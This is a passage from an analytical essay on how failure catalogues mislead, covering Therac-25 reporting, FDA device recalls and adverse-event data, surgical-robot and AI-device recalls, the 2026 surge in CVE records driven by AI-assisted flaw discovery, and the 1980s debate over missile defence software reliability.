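| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | Suspected a faulty switch, changed the design and claimed a 100,000-fold improvement in safety |
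| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Wrote that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there were apparently no similar cases |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Said that an overdose was impossible and that it knew of no others |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Reproduced the failure after the hospital's physicist explained how |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | Found the second defect and told users how to avoid it nine days later |

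These answers affected what the hospitals did. Yakima's physicist later wrote that the claimed improvement in safety had kept the staff from suspecting an overdose in 1985. They had considered the patient's heating pad instead, and X-rayed it to compare its wires with the stripes on her skin. Tyler began using its machine again on 7 April 1986, and four days later it fatally injured a second patient. This time Tyler's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. Users at other hospitals got most of their information from one another.

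US law at the time required manufacturers and importers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them, but hospitals had no such duty. A company that did not believe its machine had caused the harm could therefore leave the regulator uninformed. The newer reporting duties for AI developers carry the same risk. The FDA first heard about the Tyler overdoses from the Texas health department. As far as Leveson and Turner could determine, nobody reported the Marietta overdose to the agency until after the Tyler overdoses.

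### Recalls and adverse event reports

Congress changed the law in 1990 so that hospitals must also report such events to the manufacturer and the FDA. The reports go into the MAUDE database, and the FDA warns against using it to calculate rates.

The FDA also keeps a database of recalls, which Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2013) describe in *Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices*. A recall is a decision, usually the manufacturer's, to correct or withdraw a device that is defective or otherwise breaks the law. Unlike a report to MAUDE, a recall doesn't need an event to prompt it, so a device can be recalled before it has hurt anyone. The FDA puts recalls into three classes. Class I means a reasonable chance of serious harm or death, class II means that harm is likely to be temporary or that serious harm is unlikely, and class III means that harm is unlikely.

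Recalls are better documented than press stories, and the manufacturer has usually accepted that the defect exists. But the number of recalls depends on how willing companies are to announce them, and each recall counts once whether it covers 11 surgical instruments or hundreds of thousands of pumps.

### Fifteen years of software recalls

Wallace and Kuhn's *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* (2001) covers 383 recalls from 1983 to 1997 that involved software. From 1983 to 1991, software accounted for 6% of all device recalls. Wallace and Kuhn could identify the type of defect in 342 of the 383 cases. Of these, 43% were logic errors, 24% were calculation errors, and only 4% were requirements errors. The requirements figure is probably too low. When a device mishandled two simultaneous events, it was rarely clear from the recall notice whether a programmer had made a mistake or nobody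 had specified what should happen, and Wallace and Kuhn usually classed such cases as logic errors.

For 109 recalls, the notice had enough detail to work out what triggered the failure. Only three of these failures needed more than two conditions. One that needed two was in a ventilator, which could fail when its altitude setting was zero metres and its air flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. The most complicated case was a drug pump that could fail if it had given a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed its clock and the battery was charged.

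Wallace and Kuhn conclude that testers could have found 98% of these defects by trying every pair of settings (106 out of 109 is closer to 97%). This takes far fewer tests than trying every combination. A device with 20 inputs and ten settings for each has 10²⁰ combinations. It has 190 pairs of inputs with 100 pairs of settings each, or 19,000 pairs to try. Each test sets all 20 inputs and so covers 190 of these pairs, which means at least 100 tests are necessary. Wallace and Kuhn cite a method that needs 180.

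Testing pairs can find many defects with relatively few tests, but the 98% is probably too high for device software in general. The other 233 notices lacked the detail to judge, and many contained little more than "software error". Manufacturers can describe a simple trigger in a sentence but may never work out a complicated one, so the detailed notices probably overrepresent simple triggers. Testers also have to know what to vary. One device gave the wrong warning when used with old electrodes, and a tester might not have thought of the electrodes' age as an input. Testing all pairs of settings would also have missed the Tyler defect, which needed a change of setting within eight seconds.

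Wallace and Kuhn say that none of the failures in their set caused a death or serious injury. Yet the FDA gave the Therac-25 recall its most serious rating in 1987, in the middle of the period they studied. Either their set leaves out recalls that followed serious injuries, or the statement is wrong. If those recalls are missing, the percentages may not hold for the defects that did the most harm.

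### Counting recalls or counting devices

Alemzadeh and colleagues (2013) searched the stated reasons for 5,294 recalls from 2006 to 2011, using their own list of 461 words that suggested a computer problem, and checked the matches by hand. This left 1,210 recalls in which the software, electronics, battery, sensors or other computer parts had failed.

Software was responsible for 64% of these recalls, but for only 14 of the 42 class I recalls and 19% of the 12 million devices covered. Cost may be one reason for the difference. Manufacturers dealt with 80% of the software recalls by issuing a new version, whereas nearly three quarters of the recalls for faulty electronics meant repairing, replacing or removing the device. A company can more easily afford to recall a device for a minor defect if the remedy is a download, so the low cost of repairing software may have raised its share of recalls.

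Neither percentage measures harm. A recall of a million devices may be for a defect that would not have injured anyone, and the recall database does not record what happened to patients.

### Reports about surgical robots

A surgical robot holds the instruments while a surgeon moves them from a console. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, used a language-processing program to extract 10,624 reports about such robots from MAUDE for 2000 to 2013, and reviewed the results by hand. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports.

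Surgical robots did not cause all of the reported deaths. Reporters blamed the ordinary risks of surgery in half of the 86 death reports from before 2013, the patient's health in 12% and a mistake by the staff in 7%. They gave no cause in the rest. Device malfunctions contributed to 62% of the injuries. Few of the malfunctions clearly involved software, and the most common specific problem was a broken or burnt piece of an instrument falling into the patient.

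Unlike most users of MAUDE, Alemzadeh and colleagues also estimated how many operations were performed. They put the total at about 1.75 million robotic operations in the United States, of which about 0.6% had a report. They infer that the great majority of operations went well, that reported deaths and injuries stayed at around 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007, and that heart, chest, head and neck surgery was riskier than other kinds. Those specialties had 52 reported deaths per 100,000 operations, compared with 5.7 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery.

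The counts of operations are partly guesswork. For 2004 to 2009, the researchers measured the heights of bars on graphs in the manufacturer's presentations to investors, and took the highest figure when sources disagreed. They had no count of heart, chest, head and neck operations, so they subtracted the other specialties from the total and used the remainder. Errors in these estimates would have to be large to account for a ninefold difference in deaths. But patients who need heart surgery are more likely to die with or without a robot, and the researchers say that the data cannot show whether robotic surgery is safer than other surgery.

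The steady rate of deaths and injuries is weak evidence that safety had not changed. Of the 1,535 reports of a death or injury, 996 reached the FDA in 2013 alone. The researchers assigned each event to the year it happened, so the rate could stay level only if many of the 2013 reports concerned operations from earlier years. The same study done a year earlier would have found only about 540 deaths and injuries. The manufacturer had changed its reporting practices in 2012, mainly for broken cables, and in early 2013 the FDA and the press raised concerns about the robots. Lawsuits may also have brought old cases to light.

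Later writers dropped some of these cautions. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (2026) presents the figures under the heading of adverse event "incidence", which normally means how often something happens. It also lists 5% of the reports as "system/software errors". In the original study these were "system errors", which the robot's safety mechanisms raise when they detect a problem they cannot correct, whether or not software caused it.

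### How many events go unreported

In November 1989 the head of the General Accounting Office, the congressional watchdog now called the Government Accountability Office, testified about the reporting rules. Leveson and Turner cite the office's finding that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Hospitals were not yet required to report these events.

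The robotic surgery study allows a rough estimate of how many malfunctions were reported after the law changed. Individual hospitals had published their own counts of robot malfunctions, which averaged 3% of operations, while the MAUDE reports came to 0.46%. If the hospitals were typical and counted the same kinds of malfunction, MAUDE received about 15% of them, though the share could be from 11% to 24% because the hospitals' average is uncertain. This estimate may understate how well the law works, since hospitals may have counted minor malfunctions that nobody had to report. It also covers only one kind of machine, so comparing it with the figure of under 1% does not show that the 1990 law improved reporting.

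Alemzadeh and colleagues assume that deaths and injuries are reported to the FDA more reliably than malfunctions. This is probably true, but the evidence is thin. They found reports of a death or injury in 0.08% of operations, while the lowest complication rate in earlier studies of robotic surgery was 2%. Most surgical complications have nothing to do with a device, so the difference between these rates does not measure under-reporting. In an appendix to an earlier version of the paper, Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2015) state that their estimates assume the missing events resemble the reported ones, which is unlikely if people report deaths more readily than malfunctions.

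Some kinds of failure hardly appear in MAUDE. The 2013 recall study cites a count of 142 malware infections of medical devices between 2009 and 2011, none of which was in the database. Alemzadeh and colleagues searched it themselves and found three reports of such infections. They also found serious recalls covering about 18,500 X-ray and image-processing systems, but only one death and one injury in MAUDE that reporters had linked to computer problems in those types of device. The recalls may have come before patients were harmed. Harm may also have gone unreported, because a patient who gets the wrong treatment after a scan is mislabelled may never learn of the error.

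### Devices that use AI

By August 2024 the FDA had authorised 950 devices that use AI, many of which analyse scans or other measurements. Nearly all reached the market through 510(k) clearance, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale, without having to run a trial on patients. The Therac-25 went through the same kind of process.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked the 950 devices against the recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

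The 43% exaggerates how early recalls happen, because a device cleared in 2023 had not been on sale long enough to have a late recall. Allowing for this, Lee and colleagues report that about 3.4% of devices had their first recall within a year, another 3.1% in the next two years and 1.7% in the two years after that. The risk in the first year was therefore about twice the yearly risk in the next two. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) followed 903 devices and found that 43 had a recall, after a median of 458 days.

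The two studies differ on whether testing a device on patients or their data beforehand makes a recall less likely. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with no information about clinical studies had a 39% higher rate of recall, but their interval runs from 16% lower to three and a half times as high. Their result is too uncertain to support their claim that the missing information is associated with more recalls. Validation probably helps, but too few devices were recalled to determine by how much.

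Neither result is adjusted for how widely hospitals use each device. This matters most for another finding by Lee and colleagues, that devices from publicly traded companies had almost six times the odds of a recall. They suggest that investors may push such companies to launch devices too early. A simpler explanation is that big companies have more customers, who find more defects.

Adverse event forms can record that AI was involved, but not very precisely. Ren and colleagues sorted MAUDE reports using an international set of codes that puts software problems in ordinary programs and AI systems into one category. The same code could therefore apply to a program that crashes and to one that runs normally but misses a tumour. Whoever files the report can explain the difference in the free text, if they know it. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) calls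 it unclear how well MAUDE captures problems with such devices.

Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the 182 recalls in Lee and colleagues' study, so manufacturers do discover some wrong answers. A hospital may find them much harder to recognise. Suppose a program that looks for strokes on brain scans finds 90 out of every 100, as its manufacturer promised. A missed stroke is then not a malfunction, and a doctor has little reason to report it. At a hospital with a different scanner, the program finds only 80. It misses twice as many strokes there, but each one looks just like those the manufacturer had allowed for. To notice the change, the hospital would have to follow up all the patients and count the missed strokes, and a report about a single patient cannot contain that count.

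## Security vulnerability records and the surge of 2026

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the main public record of security flaws, assigns numbers to vulnerabilities, which are defects that an attacker could exploit, for example to read private data or take over a computer. Most entries appear before any known harm, as some medical device recalls do. CVE gained more than 100,000 entries between January and mid-November 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025. Whether this means software became more dangerous depends on why the number rose.

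### How a flaw gets a CVE number

David Mann and Steven Christey proposed the scheme in 1999, when several organisations were building databases of flaws and had no common names for them. Rapid7 (2018), a security company, gives the example of someone asking whether a tool could detect a certain kind of flaw in Windows NT and hearing "Which one?" in reply. A flaw now usually gets its number in four steps:

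1. Someone finds the flaw, usually by looking for it. They may read the code, feed the program random inputs or have an AI model search it.
2. The finder tells the software's maintainers privately. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), new flaws usually stay private for 90 days or until a repair is available.
3. An authorised organisation assigns a number. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) lists Microsoft, Oracle, GitHub and VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, among these organisations.
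4. The organisation publishes a record of the flaw, and other databases, such as the US National Vulnerability Database, copy it.

An entry therefore describes a defect, rather than an event as in an incident list. The number of entries depends on how many vulnerabilities exist, how likely people are to find each one, and how likely a discovered one is to get an entry. Suppose a program has 1,000 vulnerabilities, and half of those that people find get entries. If people find 2% of them one year and 20% the next, the entries rise from 10 to about 100. The program is no worse than before, and it becomes safer if the maintainers fix the flaws.

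Like the rarest defects in IBM's records, many vulnerabilities would hardly ever cause a failure in ordinary use, but an attacker who knows the trigger can cause that failure on purpose.

### Christey and Martin's critique

Christey later helped maintain CVE, and Brian Martin (not the social scientist who reviewed MacKenzie's book) worked on a separate database. In *Buying Into the Bias*, Christey and Martin (2013) complained that journalists, academics and companies kept using such databases to compare the security of products without understanding how the entries got there. They described four biases that can affect researchers, vendors and databases.

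| Bias | What it affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Which software and which flaws people examine | In 2008 one researcher with a simple method caused a spike in a single type of flaw |
| Publication | Which findings people make public | A researcher who had published many flaws in industrial control systems began keeping the details private to help his new business |
| Abstraction | How many entries the same flaws produce | One database gives ten flaws a single number and another gives them ten. Vendors may announce one flaw several times because several products contain it |
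| Measurement | How accurately people check and rate a flaw | Researchers may overrate a flaw and vendors underrate it. Databases often give a vague report the worst possible score |

These biases were still easy to find in 2026. Anthropic (2026) lists one of its findings in the FreeBSD operating system under two CVE numbers, apparently because the finding combined two flaws. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, cites an analysis in which Anthropic's model, Claude, rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high severity, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Christey and Martin would expect finders and maintainers to err in opposite directions, so the true share may lie in between.

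Product rankings based on CVE counts are especially unreliable. Tripwire criticises headlines that named Android the most vulnerable product of 2016. Apple's OS X had ranked first the year before. In the first half of 2026, Linux had 2,308 CVE entries and Microsoft had 843, according to a Linux maintainer who posts as gregkh. He complained that other vendors submit only the flaws they want to. If he is right, a vendor can improve its ranking by reporting fewer flaws.

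### The count doubles

Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. The CVE scheme took until April 2018 to reach its first 100,000 numbers, according to Rapid7's *CVE 100K* (2018).

Forecasters did not expect so many records. In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) predicted about 59,000 for the year, though it thought 100,000 possible, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). It raised the forecast to about 66,000 in June. Google counted 5,045 records in January and 10,740 in August, and IBTimes Australia's *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026) puts October's total at nearly 17,500.

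VulnCheck's Josh Bressers says AI-assisted searching undeniably accounts for most of the increase. No complete count supports this, because CVE records have no standard label for flaws that AI found. In the first half of the year, VulnCheck could attribute only 1,061 flaws to AI, out of tens of thousands. The increase also has other causes. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that GitHub and VulnCheck had filled in old records, and Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks these counts, adds that more organisations can now issue CVE numbers.

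Even so, Bressers is probably right, because vendors also found far more flaws in their own products. In July Oracle repaired 1,449 flaws, compared with 309 in the same update a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Microsoft disclosed 642 that month, nearly five times as many as in July 2025. Clubic reports that Microsoft repaired more than a thousand in November and even more in October. New rules about who may issue numbers would not have made these companies repair more flaws.

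### Old code and new code

Google's Chrome browser provides the clearest evidence that search effort drove the increase. An update in summer 2026 fixed 433 flaws, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier. Google's programmers are unlikely to have become so much more careless in a year. Google reported 401 of the 433 flaws, and its director of engineering for Chrome credited better AI models and more investment in searching. Most of the flaws had presumably been in the browser for some time, exposing users before anyone recorded them.

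Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, according to Хакер's *Исследователи пытаются понять, сколько уязвимостей обнаружила Claude Mythos* (2026). These cases show that such old flaws exist, but they are a poor guide to the typical age because a company announcing a new model will naturally pick striking examples. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws for one version of Firefox after an AI search, but that search was aimed at old flaws, so it could not have shown how common new ones are.

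The kinds of flaw in the record also depend on where people search, much as the contents of AI incident databases depend on press attention. Google's researchers found that half of the flaws they attributed to AI discovery allowed an attacker to run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. They think this is largely because people chose to direct AI at the most sensitive parts of systems (Help Net Security, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, 2026). The difference therefore does not show that AI is twice as good at finding dangerous flaws, or that software now has more of them.

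New code accounts for at least part of the increase. Google counted more than 1,500 flaws in AI-related software from January to August 2026, and much of that software is recent. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had 495 entries in the first half of the year, more than Oracle or Apple. But Zero Day Clock has about 58,000 entries for January to August, so AI-related software makes up less than 3% of them. New code as a whole must account for a larger share, because programmers also add new code to old products.

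The record is even less informative about AI-written code. FIRST's forecasters point out that AI assistants produce throwaway applications whose flaws never reach any registry. Cloud companies also often repair flaws on their own servers without requesting a number. A fall in code quality could therefore go largely unrecorded if it mostly affected private or short-lived programs.

Researchers could test the explanation on open-source software by finding when programmers introduced each flaw, then comparing flaws per line in old and new code that people had searched equally hard. If the rate were rising in the newest code, worse programming would explain part of the increase. The counts by VulnCheck and Google described here group flaws by other attributes, such as severity and exploitation. For now, more searching is the best explanation for the jumps at large vendors with old products, and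 nobody can say how much of the remaining increase comes from new code.

### How many flaws attackers used

VulnCheck also keeps a list of flaws that attackers have exploited, which is closer to an incident catalogue. Clubic reports that VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to this list in 2026, or about 1.4% of the year's new entries, and that this share has been stable. A stable share still means that the number of exploited flaws doubles when the total doubles.

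The share also depends on who tracks exploitation. Google put it at 0.23% for January to August, about a sixth of VulnCheck's figure. Zero Day Clock chooses not to divide the number of exploited flaws by the number of published ones, partly because allowing more organizations to issue CVE numbers increased the number of entries but not the number of exploited flaws. The share is also hard to interpret because exploitation often comes well after publication. The median delay was 80 days in the first half of 2026, so attackers had not had long to use the flaws published that autumn, and some of those they exploited in 2026 came from earlier years.

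Early in the year, exploitation seemed to lag well behind discovery. Business Standard reported in July that the US government's list of exploited flaws showed no rise. VulnCheck's list gained nearly 500 flaws in the first half of the year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). If the later total uses the same rules, VulnCheck's list gained more than 850 in the next four and a half months, over twice the earlier monthly rate. That suggests attackers were using more flaws, though VulnCheck may also have become better at detecting attacks. Neither list records how many victims each flaw had, so a flaw used once counts as much as one used against thousands of companies.

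Publishing a flaw can make an attack more likely. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the XWEB EVO, a controller that supermarkets use to run their refrigerators. One hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the National Vulnerability Database, VulnCheck's decoy systems recorded the first attempt to exploit them. The manufacturer had stopped releasing fixes for the device in March, so supermarkets could only keep it off the internet or replace it.

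### Flaws reported and flaws repaired

Finding flaws makes software safer only if somebody fixes them. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos to look for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software and publishes a ledger of the results.

By 2 November, Anthropic's models had identified 37,966 possible flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites a VulnCheck analysis in which the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 of 5,087 reported flaws as patched, because it counts every repair that maintainers have released since a flaw was reported, whatever its status in the ledger. The share repaired is thus 0.6% of all possible flaws by the ledger's count, or 12%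 of reported flaws by the dashboard's. The second figure is the fairer measure of maintainers' progress, since they cannot repair a flaw that nobody has told them about. Many had probably also had little time, as the ledger had more than doubled since early September.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, and puts flaws that were already known under "withdrawn", a category with 419 entries. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also cites 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and repairing the flaws first, which misreads the category. The duplicates do show that a raw total of AI findings can count the same defect more than once.

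VulnCheck's claim about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 94.2% of them as real. But Anthropic had sent 3,225 others to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, reviewed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. The 94.2% rate therefore can't be applied to unreviewed findings, especially since Anthropic had the firms start with those it considered most serious.

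Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the companies in Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That is more than the number of entries added to the CVE record from January to mid-November. Many of these flaws may never get a CVE number. If one in five does, they will account for about 26,000 entries, and those not yet published could raise the 2027 count even if programmers introduce no new flaws.

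## The 1980s argument that missile defence software would fail

Most software improves because users find its flaws and report them to someone who can repair them. In 1985 critics of a planned American missile defence argued that its software could not be improved this way, because its first realistic test would be a nuclear war. Some based their case on the nature of software and others on past failures. Supporters replied with examples of systems that had worked.

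### A defence with little time for people

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars. Its planners imagined satellites and ground stations that would detect Soviet missiles and shoot them down at several stages of their flight. Battle management software would distinguish warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check which shots had hit.

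A Soviet missile would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. In that time, the software might have to deal with thousands of launches, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys (Adams, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*). *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) estimates that the first layer of the defence would have only about 90 seconds from the detection of a launch, which would leave national leaders virtually no chance to make a decision.

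Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who ran the programme, suggested putting important parts of the system under automatic control only during a crisis. Borning objected that a crisis was the worst time for the system to start by accident, because each side might respond to the other's alerts.

### Parnas's argument from the nature of software

David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft, resigned from SDI's advisory panel on battle management in June 1985. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) gives his reasons in eight short essays.

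He began by contrasting software with most other engineered things. A slightly heavier lorry bends a bridge slightly more, so engineers can test a few loads and calculate the rest. A computer chip can behave in far more varied ways, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test completely. In software, a small change in the input can produce completely different behaviour, and few parts of a program repeat. Programmers therefore work by trial and error, and companies release a program once they are finding new errors slowly enough, after which users find more.

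Parnas then listed six properties of missile defence software that would make this process fail:

1. Nobody could know beforehand how enemy missiles and decoys would behave, so the software might rest on wrong assumptions.
2. An attack would knock out an unpredictable set of sensors, computers and communication links. Known methods for coping with breakdowns needed them to be predictable, rare and independent.
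3. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions.
4. The war would be too short for programmers to repair anything.
5. The calculations would have strict deadlines, but nobody could predict how many the computers would have to do.
6. The system would connect many sensors and weapons, each with software of its own that kept changing.

He concluded that nobody could ever be confident that the system would work. The third and fourth properties matter most, because programmers on other projects have coped with awkward inputs, breakdowns and deadlines by testing and repairing their software.

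Parnas also considered possible remedies. Better programming methods reduced errors but relied on experience with similar systems, and no similar systems existed. The rule-based artificial intelligence of the time produced programs whose behaviour was hard to predict. The mathematical proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. Proofs have since become possible for much larger programs, but he also objected that nobody could write a trustworthy specification for a battle with unknown weapons, and that objection still holds.

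Past failures play a small part in the essays. Parnas mentions a space shuttle launch stopped by a rare sequence of events, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. He also describes his own project to rewrite a Navy program. The project began in 1977, was supposed to take two to four years and was still unfinished when he wrote. Because he doesn't count failures, the selection effects in catalogues hardly affect his argument, but he also can't say how unreliable missile defence software would be.

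John McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence at Stanford, had complained that no principle of computer science showed such a program to be impossible. In a reply that Neumann published in the RISKS Forum that August, Parnas said he was making a weaker claim, that nobody could know that the program had been debugged. The essays sometimes make a stronger claim. In one, he says he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted.

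The weaker claim is much easier to defend, and Butler and Finelli's later calculations about testing support it. Whether it was a reason to abandon SDI depended on what the defence was for. Parnas took Reagan's goal literally. According to Adams, however, Danny Cohen, who chaired the advisory panel, thought any progress towards a missile defence would be a major accomplishment. A government would need great confidence in the software if it planned to give up its own nuclear missiles, but less if it only wanted to make an attack less attractive.

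### Borning's argument from false alerts

Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, relied more on past failures. His main example began at 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a display at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers, showed two missiles approaching from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Staff telephoned NORAD, which ran the warning system and had no sign of an attack. The display cleared and then showed missiles launched from the Soviet Union. The crews of about 100 B-52 bombers received orders to start their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii.

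Officers at three command posts conferred and realised that their displays disagreed and the supposed attack followed no logical pattern. They cancelled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds. NORAD left the equipment unchanged in the hope that the error would recur, which it did three days later.

The cause was a faulty chip in a computer that passed warnings from NORAD to the other command posts. To show that the connection was working, this computer constantly sent messages in the same form as a real warning, with a zero for the number of missiles. The chip replaced the zeros with random digits. The designers had not included any of the standard checks for corrupted messages.

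Borning listed several sources of failure, and his examples show how varied they were.

| Source of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Broken hardware and a missing check | The false alerts of June 1980 |
| Operator's mistake | In November 1979 a tape of a simulated attack ran on a computer connected to the live warning system, and ten fighters took off |
| Incomplete specification | In October 1960 a radar in Greenland detected the rising moon, and the system reported a massive attack with 99.9% certainty |
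| Wrong model of the world | The Gemini V capsule landed 100 miles off target because a programmer had ignored the Earth's motion around the Sun |
| Repair that added a defect | A correction to the space shuttle's software left a 1 in 67 chance that its computers would start out of step, which delayed the first launch |

Borning concluded from this that there was "considerable doubt" that military systems could be reliable enough, though he did not try to prove that they would fail. He thought the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles in 1979 or 1980, because officers had time to use their judgement and the procedures called for radar to confirm satellite reports. He was more worried about several mistakes coinciding during a crisis.

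The list is good enough for that conclusion, which requires only that some such failures have happened. It also shows why SDI worried him. The officers took more than three minutes to cancel the first June alert, and the first layer of a missile defence would have only 90 seconds to act.

Borning's examples can't show how often such failures happen, or in which country. In a shorter version of *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, he explains that most of them are American because those were the data he had. He knew of no reports of Soviet false alerts, but this was little evidence that there were none, because the Pentagon said that it would not have disclosed the American ones if hints had not leaked to the press.

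### Systems that worked without a full test

Martin Moore, a software analyst at a US Air Force base, objected in the RISKS Forum to a newspaper's statement that a realistic test of SDI would require a practice nuclear war. He had written most of the software for the central computer of Cape Canaveral's range safety system, which destroys rockets that stray towards populated areas. Nobody could test the system fully without deliberately blowing up a missile. If it failed to destroy a stray rocket, thousands of people could die, and if it fired by mistake, it could destroy a space shuttle. Moore still judged the risk of failure acceptably low.

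Moore's example shows that engineers do accept some critical systems without a full test. But it is a much easier case than SDI, because the people at Cape Canaveral know which rocket they are watching and when it will launch, and nobody is trying to deceive them. He was also judging his own work, and he gave no figures. He did agree with the critics that if any risk of failure was too great, the only alternative was not to build the system.

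Two unpublished drafts in McCarthy's files use telephone switching as an example. *Computing for SDI* (1985) says that AT&T's electronic switching program was about as long as the SDI program was expected to be, at 10 million instructions, and that it worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. *Statement on SDI* (1985), written about ten days later, puts the switching program at close to 50 million lines. Neither draft gives a source, so the example needs checking before anyone relies on it.

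The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, disputed the comparison with the telephone system. Its report *SDI* (1988) says that the long-distance network became highly dependable only after long use and many modifications. The network's task is also simpler than missile defence, even if its software is not. *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network* (1997) describes that task as connecting point A with point B. A telephone company can also survive serious failures on the first day of service.

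The Office of Technology Assessment thought there was a significant chance that a missile defence would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. It defined catastrophic failure as achieving no more than 10% of expected performance, for example stopping 1,000 warheads instead of 10,000. This was a judgement rather than a calculation. The study's advisory panel included Parnas and people who had worked on SDI.

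SDI officials replied that the armed forces had deployed other systems without complete testing, including Minuteman nuclear missiles and AEGIS, which defends ships. But deploying a system doesn't show that it works, and nobody has ever fired a Minuteman in a war. Two months after the report came out, a warship with AEGIS shot down an Iranian airliner, one of the three airliners in MacKenzie's count of computer-related deaths.

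### Changing the problem

The advisory panel accepted much of what Parnas said. Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day with its members in August 1985, reported in the RISKS Forum that they agreed the techniques of the time could not produce the software in the original plan. They hoped to change the plan to make the software feasible.

One idea was to let each satellite act mostly on its own and treat messages from the others as hints. A satellite that malfunctioned could restart and find the missiles again within a few moments. Some members suggested that the defence didn't have to work as long as it deterred an attack. Another proposal was to put the software in orbit five or ten years before the weapons and watch how it behaved, but somebody pointed out that this would not test the most important parts.

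The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* also argued that decentralising the system would divide the software into smaller, more manageable problems. Borning had already objected in 1987 that each station would have to do the work of the whole system, and that the stations would still affect one another, for instance if the noise from one station destroying a warhead confused another's sensors. Copies of the same program would share the same defects, as the two units on Ariane 5 did. Independent stations would protect against broken hardware and lost communications, but much less against a wrong assumption about Soviet decoys that was built into every copy.

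Horning would not have taken responsibility for producing the software, but he wasn't certain it was impossible. He expected the designers to sacrifice reliability before speed or range, because reliability is harder to see before deployment. The United States never built the full system, so nobody found out who was right.

### What a list of failures leaves out

McCarthy also complained that the RISKS Forum was one-sided, because it covered the dangers of using computers and ignored the dangers of doing without them. Neumann told readers bothered by such imbalance to help correct it. But people who read a digest about risks are unlikely to write in about a system that worked.

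Suppose critics list 20 large systems that failed badly the first time they faced real conditions. Those 20 would be 80% of all large systems if engineers had built 25, but only 1% if they had built 2,000. The list would be the same in both cases, so it can't show that a new system will probably fail.

Examples of successes have the same weakness. If AT&T's program did work at once, it disproves the claim that no program of that size can, but it is weak evidence about whether the next one will. A fair comparison would include every large military system introduced in some period, whatever its outcome, and record how each performed when first used. There would probably be few of them, and some would have no result because nobody had used them in a war. Even warning systems, which run all the time, have an incomplete peacetime record, because it can include false alarms but not missed attacks.

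The missing successes therefore weaken any prediction that SDI would fail. They matter less to the argument that nobody could be confident it would work, because that argument depends mainly on the lack of realistic tests. Supporters who wanted the country to rely on the defence had to provide evidence that it would work, and a few successes on easier tasks were not enough.

### The Patriot at Dhahran

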